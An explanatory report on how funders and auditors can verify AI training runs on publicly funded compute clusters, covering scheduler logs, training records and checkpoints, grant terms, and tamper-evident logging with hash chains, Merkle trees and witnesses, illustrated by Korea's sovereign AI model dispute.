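# Tamper-Resistant Workload Logs and Verifiable Training Records on Public Compute Clusters

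## What has to be proved when a model is trained on public compute

A public cluster is a computing facility that a state runs or pays for, and where outside organisations receive computing time. Some of them use the time to train AI models, and the grant may carry conditions, such as training only the model in the application, excluding certain data, or training from scratch instead of adapting someone else's model. Questions about whether the developer met the conditions tend to come up later, when the chips are running other jobs and only records remain. The cluster's operator has a workload log, which lists the jobs that ran, for whom, when and on which chips. The developer may have a training record, which contains the code, settings, data order and saved intermediate states of one run. A verifier who was not there, such as a funding body or an outside auditor, has to decide what these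 files prove.

South Korea had a dispute of this kind in January 2026. Its science ministry runs a competition to build a national AI model. The government gives teams datasets and access to GPUs (the chips used for training), and eliminated teams lose the GPUs, according to The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game* (2026). The main condition, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, is that the models are domestic and their makers did everything from design to pre-training themselves. A reworked foreign model does not qualify, however well it performs. On 1 January, the head of a startup alleged that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. The next day, Digital Today reported, Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and saved states of the model to about 70 people from industry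 and government, and the accuser later apologised.

Two weeks later the ministry let Upstage through and dropped Naver Cloud, which had reused part of an Alibaba model unchanged. The ministry cited Naver's own technical report as evidence, and officials said they had verified the other teams' technical reports too, according to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). So the only breach the ministry acted on was one the developer had disclosed itself. Under the stricter official standard, a team that uses open-source parts must demonstrate that it reset and retrained the weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), and a technical report alone can't demonstrate this. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that by October the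 contest was entering its third evaluation, with the choice of two finalists due in February.

### A training run and the machines under it

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that determine how it turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets them. The software fills the weights with random values and then feeds the model text in batches, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each batch the model predicts every next token, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were and works out, weight by weight, how the error would change if that weight changed a little. That quantity is the gradient. In the plainest version of the method,

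new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

so a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.498. A run over two trillion tokens, in batches of four million, repeats this 500,000 times for every weight. In practice developers use a more elaborate update rule, the optimizer, which typically keeps running averages of past gradients and so has a state of its own.

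The final weights depend on the random seed and the order of the training data, as well as the data themselves. The seed is a number the software uses to generate its random choices, including the starting weights, and the same seed reproduces the same choices. Order matters because each batch updates weights that earlier batches have already changed, so the same texts in a different order lead to different final weights.

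The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state, so that the run can resume after a breakdown. Checkpoints are also the records a verifier will want most. With one checkpoint, the code, the settings and the next batches in order, a verifier can rerun that stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint, at least approximately, since chips round differently. Fine-tuning follows the same procedure but starts from the weights of a finished model. The Korean condition is therefore largely a claim about the first checkpoint, and a record that begins at step 1,000 does not show whether the condition was met.

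One chip would need years for a run of this size, so a cluster links hundreds or thousands of chips, commonly eight to a host machine. A fast network lets the chips exchange gradients at every step, and shared storage holds the data and checkpoints. Developers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues requests, assigns machines, and starts and stops the work. Clusters measure usage in GPU-hours (one chip for one hour).

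The scheduler thus has good information about who had which chips and when, but almost none about what the chips computed. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The log can also fail to distinguish the less extreme cases that worry a funding body, since a run from random weights and a fine-tuning run can leave the same kind of entry.

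### A fictional run

Suppose a state grants a developer 100,000 GPU-hours on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The developer declares that it will train a model of 8 billion parameters (for present purposes, weights) on 2 trillion tokens, starting from random values. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two go into the prediction, where each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and about four into the gradients. The total is

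6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² operations.

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they reach 40% of the peak:

0.40 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip

9.6 × 10²² ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.43 × 10⁸ chip-seconds ≈ 67,400 GPU-hours.

On 512 chips that is about five and a half days. The grant covers a little over eight days, so the declared run would leave about 32,600 GPU-hours unused. The 40% is the least certain number in the estimate. The same run would take about 89,900 GPU-hours at 30% and about 53,900 at 50%, and nobody can determine the true figure from the finished model.

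Real national projects are larger. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with 20 trillion tokens and a target of three months, which comes to roughly a million GPU-hours. Solar Open uses 12 billion of its 102 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of six gives 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations, fifteen times the fictional run. The model card of its successor, Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, lists 2 million GPU-hours.

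Yet even 480 chips is a smaller scale than some of the most detailed work on verification addresses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they warn that smaller ones would need more precise methods. A grant of 512 chips for eight days is far smaller, so methods designed for the larger activities may not work for it.

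### Why each party might prefer a false record

A developer may want to hide that it fine-tuned a foreign model and called the result its own, or that it spent part of the grant on a second model for a paying customer. Shavit treats the developer as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will try it only if it can still appear compliant. This seems about right for a grant holder, which could lose its reputation and its next grant. Such a developer is unlikely to withhold its records, but it may well edit them. An honest developer needs records that even a hostile reader will accept, as Upstage found on 2 January.

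The operator writes the workload log and normally has administrator access to every machine. It may want to hide idle capacity, a break-in or a favour to a customer. If a breach is discovered, it can be unclear whether the operator or the developer is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to report breaches. An operator can be expected to notice a breach sooner than an outside verifier, so failure to report one could indicate complicity.

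That remedy is weaker when the operator is a state that wants a particular outcome. The Korean ministry supplies the GPUs and judges whether the entries meet its condition, and it also wants the country to become one of the top three in AI. There is no sign that this biased its judgement, and it did eliminate a strong contender. But a losing team, or a foreign company that believes somebody copied its model, has little reason to accept the ministry's log as conclusive. Either would need evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty.

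Verifiers have interests too. An auditor working for a rival gains from finding a breach, and a funding body may prefer not to find one in a project it chose. A full training record also contains the weights, the code and the data, which is nearly everything a competitor could want. Baker and colleagues would therefore run the checks through technology that reveals little beyond the verdict. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that tools for verifying what chips compute could also enable far-reaching control over the chips' owners. One safeguard it mentions is to build the tools for voluntary disclosure only, with no remote monitoring.

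### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who keeps the hash of a 16-gigabyte file of weights can therefore recognise that file a year later and detect a change to even one weight.

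A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. If the operator signs the line "job 4417, 512 chips, 132 hours", anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this line, and the check fails if somebody changes 132 to 195. But the operator can still sign a false line, or sign a second version later.

A commitment lets a party fix some content now and reveal it later. For example, a developer can publish the hash of "seed 1234" followed by a long random string before the run. After the run it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the developer chose the seed beforehand. Without the random string, a verifier could discover the seed early by hashing every plausible seed until one matched. In the *OVIG* (2026) protocol, the developer posts a single hash after training that covers a whole series of saved weights and optimizer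 states. The auditors learn which stretches of the run they will check only after the hash is posted, so the developer can no longer alter the saved states at either end of those stretches.

None of this proves that a record is true, since a developer can hash and sign invented checkpoints as easily as real ones. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that lets an auditor confirm that the list of documents matches its commitment and that an unbroken chain of entries leads from the starting weights to the final ones. The paper acknowledges that these checks do not show whether the training computation was performed correctly.

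### Four claims

Verification, as Reuel and colleagues use the word, starts from a definite claim, for instance that a given model learned from a given dataset, and tries to confirm or refute it. When a developer trains on a public cluster there are four claims to keep apart. For the fictional run they are:

1. Correctness: the declared run happened as declared. The developer trained 8 billion parameters from random values on the 2 trillion tokens it named, and the run ended in the weights that it handed over.
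2. Completeness: no other run is missing from the record. Nobody used the remaining GPU-hours, or hours that the log shows as idle, to train something else.
3. Provenance: a model that turns up later, on a download site or behind a commercial service, came from this run.
4. Use: whoever deploys the model does so within the conditions of the grant.

A training record can be correct but incomplete. For example, a developer might train the declared model faithfully in five and a half days and use the remaining two and a half to train an undeclared one. A record can also be complete but incorrect, as when the log contains every job that ran but the job labelled "pre-training" was really the fine-tuning of a foreign model. A developer can show that something did not run only by accounting for everything that did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches a way to do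 this by collecting a receipt for every workload and showing that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity.

Baker and colleagues draw two similar distinctions that matter for a public cluster. They separate whether a declaration is accurate from whether the declared activity was allowed. Naver's case concerns the second question, since its report disclosed the borrowed weights and the ministry objected to the borrowing. They also separate undeclared runs on known clusters from runs on hidden ones. The records of one public cluster can help detect only the first kind, and they don't cover chips that a developer rents elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also warn that a party with something to hide will try to get past whichever of the scheme's checks is least likely to catch it. Even excellent evidence of correctness therefore does little to catch a developer whose breach is an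 unrecorded second run.

Provenance questions start from an existing model and concern its history. The accusation against Upstage was of this kind, because the accuser compared the published model with a Chinese one. Logs and checkpoints can answer such an accusation only if something links the last checkpoint to the published file. A matching hash is enough when the two are identical, but any further training changes the file and therefore its hash.

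The claim about how the model is used has even less to do with what happens on the cluster. Shavit points out that people can copy a model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore treats deployment as something to verify separately, with receipts for inference (running a finished model). Those receipts would have to come from the machines that run the model, which may belong to someone who has never dealt with the public cluster.

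## What public clusters record today and what a training record would add

Public clusters keep workload logs regardless of any plans for verification, because their operators have to allocate chips and account for the hours used. For example, the University of Cambridge's *SRCPS Privacy Policy* lists the data that the university's research computing service holds about each user, including name, institution, project, login times and IP addresses, and "job records accumulated by the job scheduler".

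Suppose the developer in the fictional run submits its pre-training as a single job, number 4417. Field names vary from one scheduler to another, but the entry would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for job 4417 | What it supports | What it leaves open | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | dev-a17 | Which login submitted the job | Who was at the keyboard | Login system |
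| Project | national-8b | Which grant pays for the hours | Whether the work served that grant | Developer, from the projects open to it |
| Job name and script | pretrain, run.sh | Which command the machines received | What the programs behind the command did | Developer |
| Start and end | 3 March 09:00 to 8 March 21:00 | When the developer held the chips | When the chips were busy | Scheduler |
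| Nodes | 64 machines with 8 chips each | Which hardware the job occupied | How the developer divided it up | Scheduler |
| GPU-hours | 67,584 | The charge against the grant | How much arithmetic the chips did | Scheduler |
| Exit state | Completed, code 0 | The script ended without reporting an error | Whether any training took place | Developer's script, through the scheduler |

The GPU-hours are the easiest field to misread, because they count how long the job held the chips, not how much work the chips did. A job that left the same 512 chips idle for five and a half days would also be recorded as 67,584 GPU-hours. One job number can also cover more than one model, since the developer could split the chips in half and train two models side by side.

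The script often reveals little about the computation because it consists of a few lines that start another program, such as train.py, from the developer's own storage. If the developer replaces train.py a week later, the log stays the same. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, can save a copy of each script with the job record if the operator turns this on, but the copy doesn't include the programs and data files that the script uses.

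Identity records are better. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each person gets a separate user ID for each project and logs in through an approved institution, usually their university. This links a job to an account and to an institution that vouches for it, though people could still share passwords.

How far a verifier can trust these fields depends on who might have changed them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that dishonest customers can fake much of the identity information but will find billing data, such as hours used, "highly difficult or impossible" to alter. The operator's administrators, however, can edit any field in an ordinary database, and could change 132 hours to 195 without leaving a trace visible to outsiders. Copies held elsewhere give some protection. Under the University of Bristol's *Data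 Privacy Policy*, accounting data go to funders and to users' home organisations, so a record that the operator later changed would no longer match their copies. Hashes that link each entry to the one before would make such a change easier to detect.

### What existing programmes require

The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs. A 2026 UK government call offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, so the fictional grant would be one of the smaller awards. The university's *Access Terms* limit use to the funded project, "in accordance with the description you have previously provided", and exclude commercial use.

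Two other provisions matter more for verification. The first requires users to supply information about their "Material", which covers software, data and computed results, "as reasonably requested by us to verify your compliance". The second is that "no backups are performed on the user data areas of the System". The university can therefore ask for a run's checkpoints, but if the developer has deleted them, there will be no backup to inspect.

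Retention rules leave a similar gap. The university keeps project logs and accounting data until two years after the service closes. For other system logs, the policy sets a maximum of five years and no minimum, so an operator that deleted them after a month would still comply. A verifier therefore can't count on those logs being available, though the rule makes sense in a policy meant to protect personal data. According to its *Access Terms and Policies*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing does record the date on which each user accepts the terms, in case the user later denies having accepted them.

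On one access route, UKRI, the UK's public research funder, does not grant all the compute hours in an award until applicants show that their intended use is "feasible and scalable". This tests whether the software runs well on many chips, and a fine-tuning job could pass as easily as a training run that starts from random weights.

In April 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what monitoring or audit prevents the use of public compute to train models that infringe copyright. Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed to "binding contractual and operational conditions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under Bristol's terms, users promise not to infringe copyright or take data without the owner's permission. The means of checking this is again their duty to supply information on request.

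The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, matches researchers with machines that public bodies and companies provide. Before the work starts, applicants have to describe the models, datasets and software they need and how they will spread the work over the chips, and calculate the hours required (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). They report much less afterwards. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists an update of two or three paragraphs after one month, another after six, and a final report of three pages.

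The application is probably the most useful of these documents for a verifier because it predates the run. If the developer requested 67,400 GPU-hours for one model and the log shows 99,840, the verifier has reason to ask about the difference, although research plans also change for good reasons.

There is no single NAIRR workload log to compare it with. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) won $35 million to run an operations centre for the programme, but the call for proposals from the National Science Foundation (NSF), *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), does not fund operating the hardware researchers use. Job records therefore originate with the individual providers. Researchers reach some of the machines through ACCESS, which also allocates NSF-funded computing. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows only "work consistent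 with the stated allocation request goals". It permits the use of logged information for "administrative, operational, accounting, monitoring and security purposes" and makes users responsible for backing up their own data.

Operators differ on whether they may look inside users' files. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre promises in its *Data Management and Retention Policy* not to do so without consent, unless its chief executive authorises an investigation into suspected fraud or misuse. The operator of Cirrus, a British academic supercomputer, reserves the right in its *Personal Data and Privacy Policy* to monitor "any data or software stored on our systems". This right is useful during a run and for as long as the files exist.

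None of these provisions requires anyone to keep a record of the model itself, such as checkpoints, a hash of the final weights, the random seed or a list of the training data. NAIRR's rule that projects make their products public as far as possible comes closest, since a published model leaves a public copy of the final weights, though not a record of how the developer arrived at them.

### What an operator can work out from its own records

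Heim and colleagues argued that companies that rent out computing already hold enough data to determine a large workload's type and how much computing it used. They had in mind a US executive order that required reports on large training runs. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but the technical argument does not depend on it.

The amount is the simpler of the two. Multiplying the number of chips by the time and by their peak speed gives a ceiling on what the developer can have computed. For the whole fictional grant this is

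100,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.56 × 10²³ operations.

The declared run needs 9.6 × 10²² operations, well within what the chips could have done. If the developer claimed to have trained the same model on 8 trillion tokens, that would take 3.84 × 10²³ operations, more than the chips could have done at full speed, and the billing record alone would be enough to refute the claim. This result depends on the number format, because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. The verifier therefore has to know which format the developer used, and the log doesn't contain that.

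Heim and colleagues first use the size of the request to infer the type of workload. In 2024, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of closely linked chips was probably planning a large training run. Data on power use and network traffic can make the inference more accurate, and commercial providers indicated in six interviews that they often collect such data already. But for a grant as small as the fictional one, the size of the request is little help in identifying the workload.

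According to the paper, providers do not normally collect a customer's code, data or training settings, and they design their services so that they can't inspect them. Grant conditions tend to concern this same information. A public operator may be better placed than a commercial one to obtain it, because it can write access into its terms, as Bristol has partly done.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that the basic data exist, rating billing records and similar metadata as "currently deployable" for monitoring. Their main limitation, according to Ansari, is incompleteness, because they cover only one provider. Ansari also finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on compute figures self-reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. On a public cluster, the operator's log can provide that check for the total hours.

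### A log with more columns

The fullest recent proposal for a richer log is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing among research, customers and other purposes, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in work on AI capabilities. Each company would keep a database that accounts for all its computing in GPU-hours.

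The "workload type" column sorts entries into research and development (R&D), external inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring. The "user" column identifies the owner of an R&D or monitoring job, or the access key or login behind an inference request. "GPU type" and "time window" apply to every entry. An ordinary scheduler could supply most of the information in these columns, apart from the workload type.

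The important addition is the "data" column, which holds the code and datasets for R&D, including training, and the tokens processed for everything else. "Model" identifies the model that ran and applies only to inference and monitoring. "Transcript" means a stored copy of the exchange with the model, not the training record that some verification papers call a transcript. The company would store this copy unless the customer has an agreement that rules out keeping data. The "feeds into training?" column marks inference whose results go back into training.

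The last column, "other", contains pointers between entries. An R&D entry points to the AI agent that started the job, if there was one, and to any workloads and agents the job started. An internal inference entry points to the R&D jobs that the inference workload launched, and a monitoring entry points to the workloads being monitored.

On a public cluster, the pointers and the training flag could reveal that a developer trained on another model's output, which an ordinary log doesn't show. Suppose a developer has promised to train from scratch, but spends its first two days generating text with a foreign model and then trains on that text. In the workload log, these would appear as two unrelated jobs. In Dean and Larsen's log, the first entry would include the foreign model's name and a flag showing that its output is used for training.

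The schema still has two gaps in what it records about a particular model. The "model" column is empty for R&D jobs, so nothing connects a training job to the weights it produced. An example entry in the proposal, for a job of 96,000 GPU-hours, lists the code and data only as "train.py" and "web-mix-v9", names that can stay the same when someone changes the files. Recording hashes of the code, the data, and each checkpoint as the software saves it would close both gaps with very little overhead.

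The reliability of a training record also depends on who fills in the new columns. Dean and Larsen would have the company write the log and an outside auditor verify the resulting disclosure. They list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership among the remaining risks. A public cluster improves on this because the operator records the hours independently. But only the developer can supply the entries for code, data and purpose, so without further checks these are no more reliable than the developer's other declarations.

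### What goes into a training record

A verifier needs the training record to do more than read declarations. For the fictional run, the record would contain roughly the following. The checkpoint sizes are calculated from the number of parameters, and the other sizes are estimates.

| Item | What a verifier needs it for | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Code and software versions | To run the same program | Tens of gigabytes with all libraries |
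| Settings and random seeds | To reproduce the starting weights and other random choices | Kilobytes |
| Hardware and layout | To allow for differences in rounding between chips | Kilobytes |
| Training data | To feed in the same text and inspect its sources | 8 terabytes, at 4 bytes per token |
| Data order | To feed in the text in the same sequence | 2 gigabytes, or nothing if the seed determines it |
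| Measurements at each step | To look for breaks or oddities in the course of training | 50 megabytes, at 100 bytes per step |
| Interruptions | To explain restarts, skipped batches and returns to earlier checkpoints | A few pages |
| Checkpoints | To restart training from a known state and compare results | 96 gigabytes each |

The list of interruptions in a training record is easy to neglect. Long runs break down, and engineers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that caused trouble. If they don't write this down, someone who repeats the run will get results that don't match the record, even if the original run was honest.

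The checkpoints take up the most space. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. With 4 bytes for the weight and 4 for each average, that makes 12 bytes per parameter:

12 × (8 × 10⁹) = 96 gigabytes per checkpoint

200 × 96 gigabytes = 19.2 terabytes.

Two hundred checkpoints over 500,000 steps is one every 2,500 steps, or about every 40 minutes. Saving one after every step would take 48 petabytes, so any practical record has long stretches of training for which the verifier has only the checkpoints at either end. Storage also grows with model size. At the same 12 bytes per parameter, Solar Open's 102 billion parameters would take 1.2 terabytes per checkpoint, or 245 terabytes for 200.

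The two records currently need not refer to each other. The entry for job 4417 does not identify a model, and a folder of checkpoints does not show which cluster produced it. The developer's software could send the operator a hash of each checkpoint as it saves the file, and the operator could store the hash and its arrival time under the job number. All 200 hashes would total 6.4 kilobytes. The developer could then no longer swap in different checkpoints after a dispute has begun, though the hashes would not prove that job 4417 computed the weights.

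### Who keeps the checkpoints, and for how long

Bristol and ACCESS both leave backups to the user, so by default the developer pays for the storage and has the only copy. If a gigabyte costs 2 cents a month, 19.2 terabytes cost about $4,600 a year, or $23,000 over five years. Slower archive storage at a fifth of the price would cost $4,600 over the same five years. Since the grant itself is worth $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, it seems reasonable for the funding body to include storage in it.

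Deciding who keeps the checkpoints is harder than settling the cost. A developer with the only copy could destroy it to hide something and claim it was lost. If the operator keeps the files, it has to secure complete models that competitors would like to have. As a compromise, the developer could deposit encrypted checkpoints with the operator and keep the key. The developer then couldn't delete the files, and although it could still refuse to unlock them, the refusal would be easy to notice.

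No retention period is obviously correct. Upstage had to produce its training logs the day after the accusation, but a dispute about a model derived from another could arise years after the original run. Keeping the training record much longer than the operator keeps its logs would be of limited use, because nobody could then compare the checkpoints with independent records of the job. The funding body should set the period when it awards the grant, before anyone knows whether the record will be embarrassing.

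Some developers will want to delete the checkpoints and keep only the hashes. Hashes that the operator received at the time can still identify and date a copy that turns up later, but nobody can recover weights from them. Once every copy of the checkpoints is gone, a verifier can't rerun the training between them or measure how closely the partly trained model resembled someone else's.

The developer could try to recreate the checkpoints by repeating the whole run from its seed, but this would take another 67,400 GPU-hours and probably wouldn't work. Large runs rarely repeat exactly unless the developer has taken special care, so even an honest developer would probably produce files that didn't match the hashes. Deleting training data does similar damage. If a licence expires and the developer has to remove some of the text, the parts of the run that used it can no longer be repeated, even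 with every checkpoint intact.

Less is lost if the developer keeps all 200 hashes but only every tenth checkpoint file, which reduces the storage to 1.9 terabytes. A verifier would then have to repeat 25,000 steps to get from one saved file to the next, which would take about 3,370 GPU-hours, instead of 2,500 steps and 337 GPU-hours. The developer could also keep all 200 sets of weights in 16-bit form without the optimizer's state, which takes 3.2 terabytes. These would be enough for comparisons with other models, but not for an accurate rerun. The grant should specify in advance which files the developer may delete, since a developer that chooses afterwards can delete the ones that would incriminate it. The developer should always have to keep the checkpoint from before the first step, because the claim that training started from random weights depends on it.

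## How a log is made tamper-evident

An administrator can rewrite an ordinary job record unnoticed, so outsiders need a better kind of log. People describe such logs as tamper-proof, tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, but these terms mean different things. Nobody could alter a tamper-proof log, but no digital record meets that standard while its keeper still holds it. A tamper-resistant log is harder to alter, for example because few people have administrator access. The keeper of a tamper-evident log can still alter it, but others can detect the change.

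Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, and one of their examples is a paper printout. Cryptography can only make a deletion detectable when somebody checks the log. This may be enough for a public cluster, since a party that wants to appear compliant has good reason to fear detection.

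### A hash chain over four jobs

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the text of that entry and the hash of the entry before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, uses the standard rule, which in plain notation is

hash of entry *j* = H(hash of entry *j* − 1 ‖ text of entry *j*),

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and the first entry uses a row of zeros as its "previous hash". Suppose the developer in the fictional run submits a short test, the pre-training job, an evaluation and then a second large job. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters. Real ones have 64.

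| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | job 4416, 64 chips, 2 hours | 0000 | 9c1e |
| 2 | job 4417, 512 chips, 132 hours | 9c1e | 47ab |
| 3 | job 4418, 8 chips, 5 hours | 47ab | e203 |
| 4 | job 4419, 512 chips, 60 hours | e203 | 5fd8 |

To check the log, a verifier starts at the top and recomputes the last column. If an administrator has changed 132 to 195 in entry 2, the verifier hashes 9c1e joined to the altered text and gets b36f instead of 47ab, so the check fails at entry 2. If the administrator also replaces 47ab with b36f, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because e203 was computed from 47ab. To hide the change, the administrator has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log, which takes a computer almost no time. The forged log then passes every check, but its final hash is no longer 5fd8, which only someone who kept the original 5fd8 can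 detect.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies the same construction to a training record. Each hash covers the weights after one step, the hash of that step's batch and the previous hash. In a simulated ten-step run, changing the weights at step 3 by 0.01 changed every hash from step 3 onwards. That follows from the definition of a hash function, so the experiment mainly illustrates the idea. The check compared the forged final hash with the genuine one, which a real verifier would need to have received beforehand.

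### Merkle trees and short proofs

A chain is awkward for a verifier who cares about only one job. To connect job 4417 to the final hash, the verifier needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. For the four jobs, let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the four entries. Then

g = H(a ‖ b), h = H(c ‖ d), root k = H(g ‖ h).

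In an inclusion proof, the operator shows that the log with root k includes job 4417 by sending the entry and two hashes, a and h. The verifier hashes the entry to get b, hashes a and b together to get g, then hashes g and h together and checks that the result is k. To pass off a different entry, the operator would have to find one that leads to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

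Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of one million entries (about 2²⁰), the proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype in which the proof for one entry among 80 million took about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

A public cluster probably doesn't need this saving, because a million 200-byte entries take up only 200 megabytes. The tree is more useful for privacy, because an inclusion proof lets the developer show a verifier the entry for job 4417 without showing anyone else's jobs.

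A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose a funding body keeps the root k of a four-job log, and the log then grows to seven jobs. The new root is H(k ‖ l), where l is the root of a tree over the three new entries. The operator sends l, and the funding body hashes it with its own copy of k and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, no l that it could find would produce a match. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the general procedure. A proof for growth from three entries to seven needs four hashes because three entries don't fill a complete tree, and a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

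Making a log tamper-evident takes negligible computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 a second in under 5 megabytes of memory. A scheduler that starts 10,000 jobs a day writes about one entry every nine seconds.

### An operator that rewrites, forks or shortens its log

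An operator can rebuild the whole tree and sign the new root with its genuine key. Schneier and Kelsey's design offers some protection against an intruder who tries the same thing. Each entry carries a code made with a secret key, and after writing the entry the machine replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine on Friday finds only Friday's key and can't forge Thursday's entries. But an operator could have kept a copy of the first key and derived all the others from it.

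Crosby and Wallach therefore treat the operator as untrusted. Outside auditors collect the signed roots as the operator issues them and demand consistency proofs between them. If the operator rewrites the log, it can't prove that the new version extends the roots the auditors already hold. The scheme works if at least one auditor is honest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about Amazon's CloudTrail, whose integrity checks for cloud logs depend on trusting Amazon and so don't help when the operator is a party to the dispute.

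A trusted timestamp, in which a service signs a root together with the date, proves that the root existed by then, but not that the operator kept only one log. The operator could keep two logs, one recording 132 hours and one recording 195, have both timestamped every day, and later produce whichever is convenient. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, therefore accepts a bare timestamp as evidence of existence and time, but not of continuity.

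Showing different logs to different people is called a split view. The funding body and the developer could each hold a root that passes every check, and never learn that the roots conflict. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open in their specification, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy since then is a witness, an outside party that remembers the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. (Designers of such logs call a signed root a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with a saved model.)

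One honest witness is enough to show that the log it saw only grew. To rule out a split view, transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends requiring signatures from a set number of witnesses in a fixed group. The number should be well over half. If a root needs three signatures out of five, two conflicting roots need six between them, so at least one witness must have signed both. If a root needs four out of five, at least three witnesses must have signed both, but two witnesses going offline would hold up every new root.

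Publishing the root can do the same job if everyone looks in the same place. For example, a state could print each day's root in its official gazette, where two conflicting roots would be hard to hide.

Deleting entries from the end of a log is harder to detect than altering entries in the middle. If the operator deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid log, and only a root issued after entry 4 reveals the loss. Mih requires an operator that publishes roots to declare the longest interval between them, so that a missing root is a warning sign. Entries after the last witnessed root have no outside protection.

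If the scheduler logs a long training job only when it ends, the operator has the whole run, 132 hours for job 4417, to decide whether to leave it out of the log. Adding a separate entry when the job starts, with a new root every hour, reduces this to about an hour plus any delay by the witnesses. A year of hourly roots takes up only 280 kilobytes.

### Jobs left out and entries that are false

If the operator never enters job 4419, the log is identical, hash for hash, to the log of a cluster on which that job never ran. The witnesses receive the same roots in both cases, so they can't tell the two clusters apart by checking those roots. Similarly, a fine-tuning job that the developer labels "pre-training" gets the same hash it would get if the label were true. Better hash functions or more witnesses can't solve either problem, because the information that would distinguish the cases never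 enters the log.

Certificate Transparency, specified by Laurie and colleagues, partly addresses omissions. It logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, in order to expose any issued to impostors. Web browsers can refuse a certificate that isn't in a public log, so anyone who wants to use one has a reason to log it. Training has no equivalent, since chips run a job whether or not anyone has recorded it. A funding body could refuse to recognise any model without a logged run, but this would only encourage developers to log the run they wanted to show.

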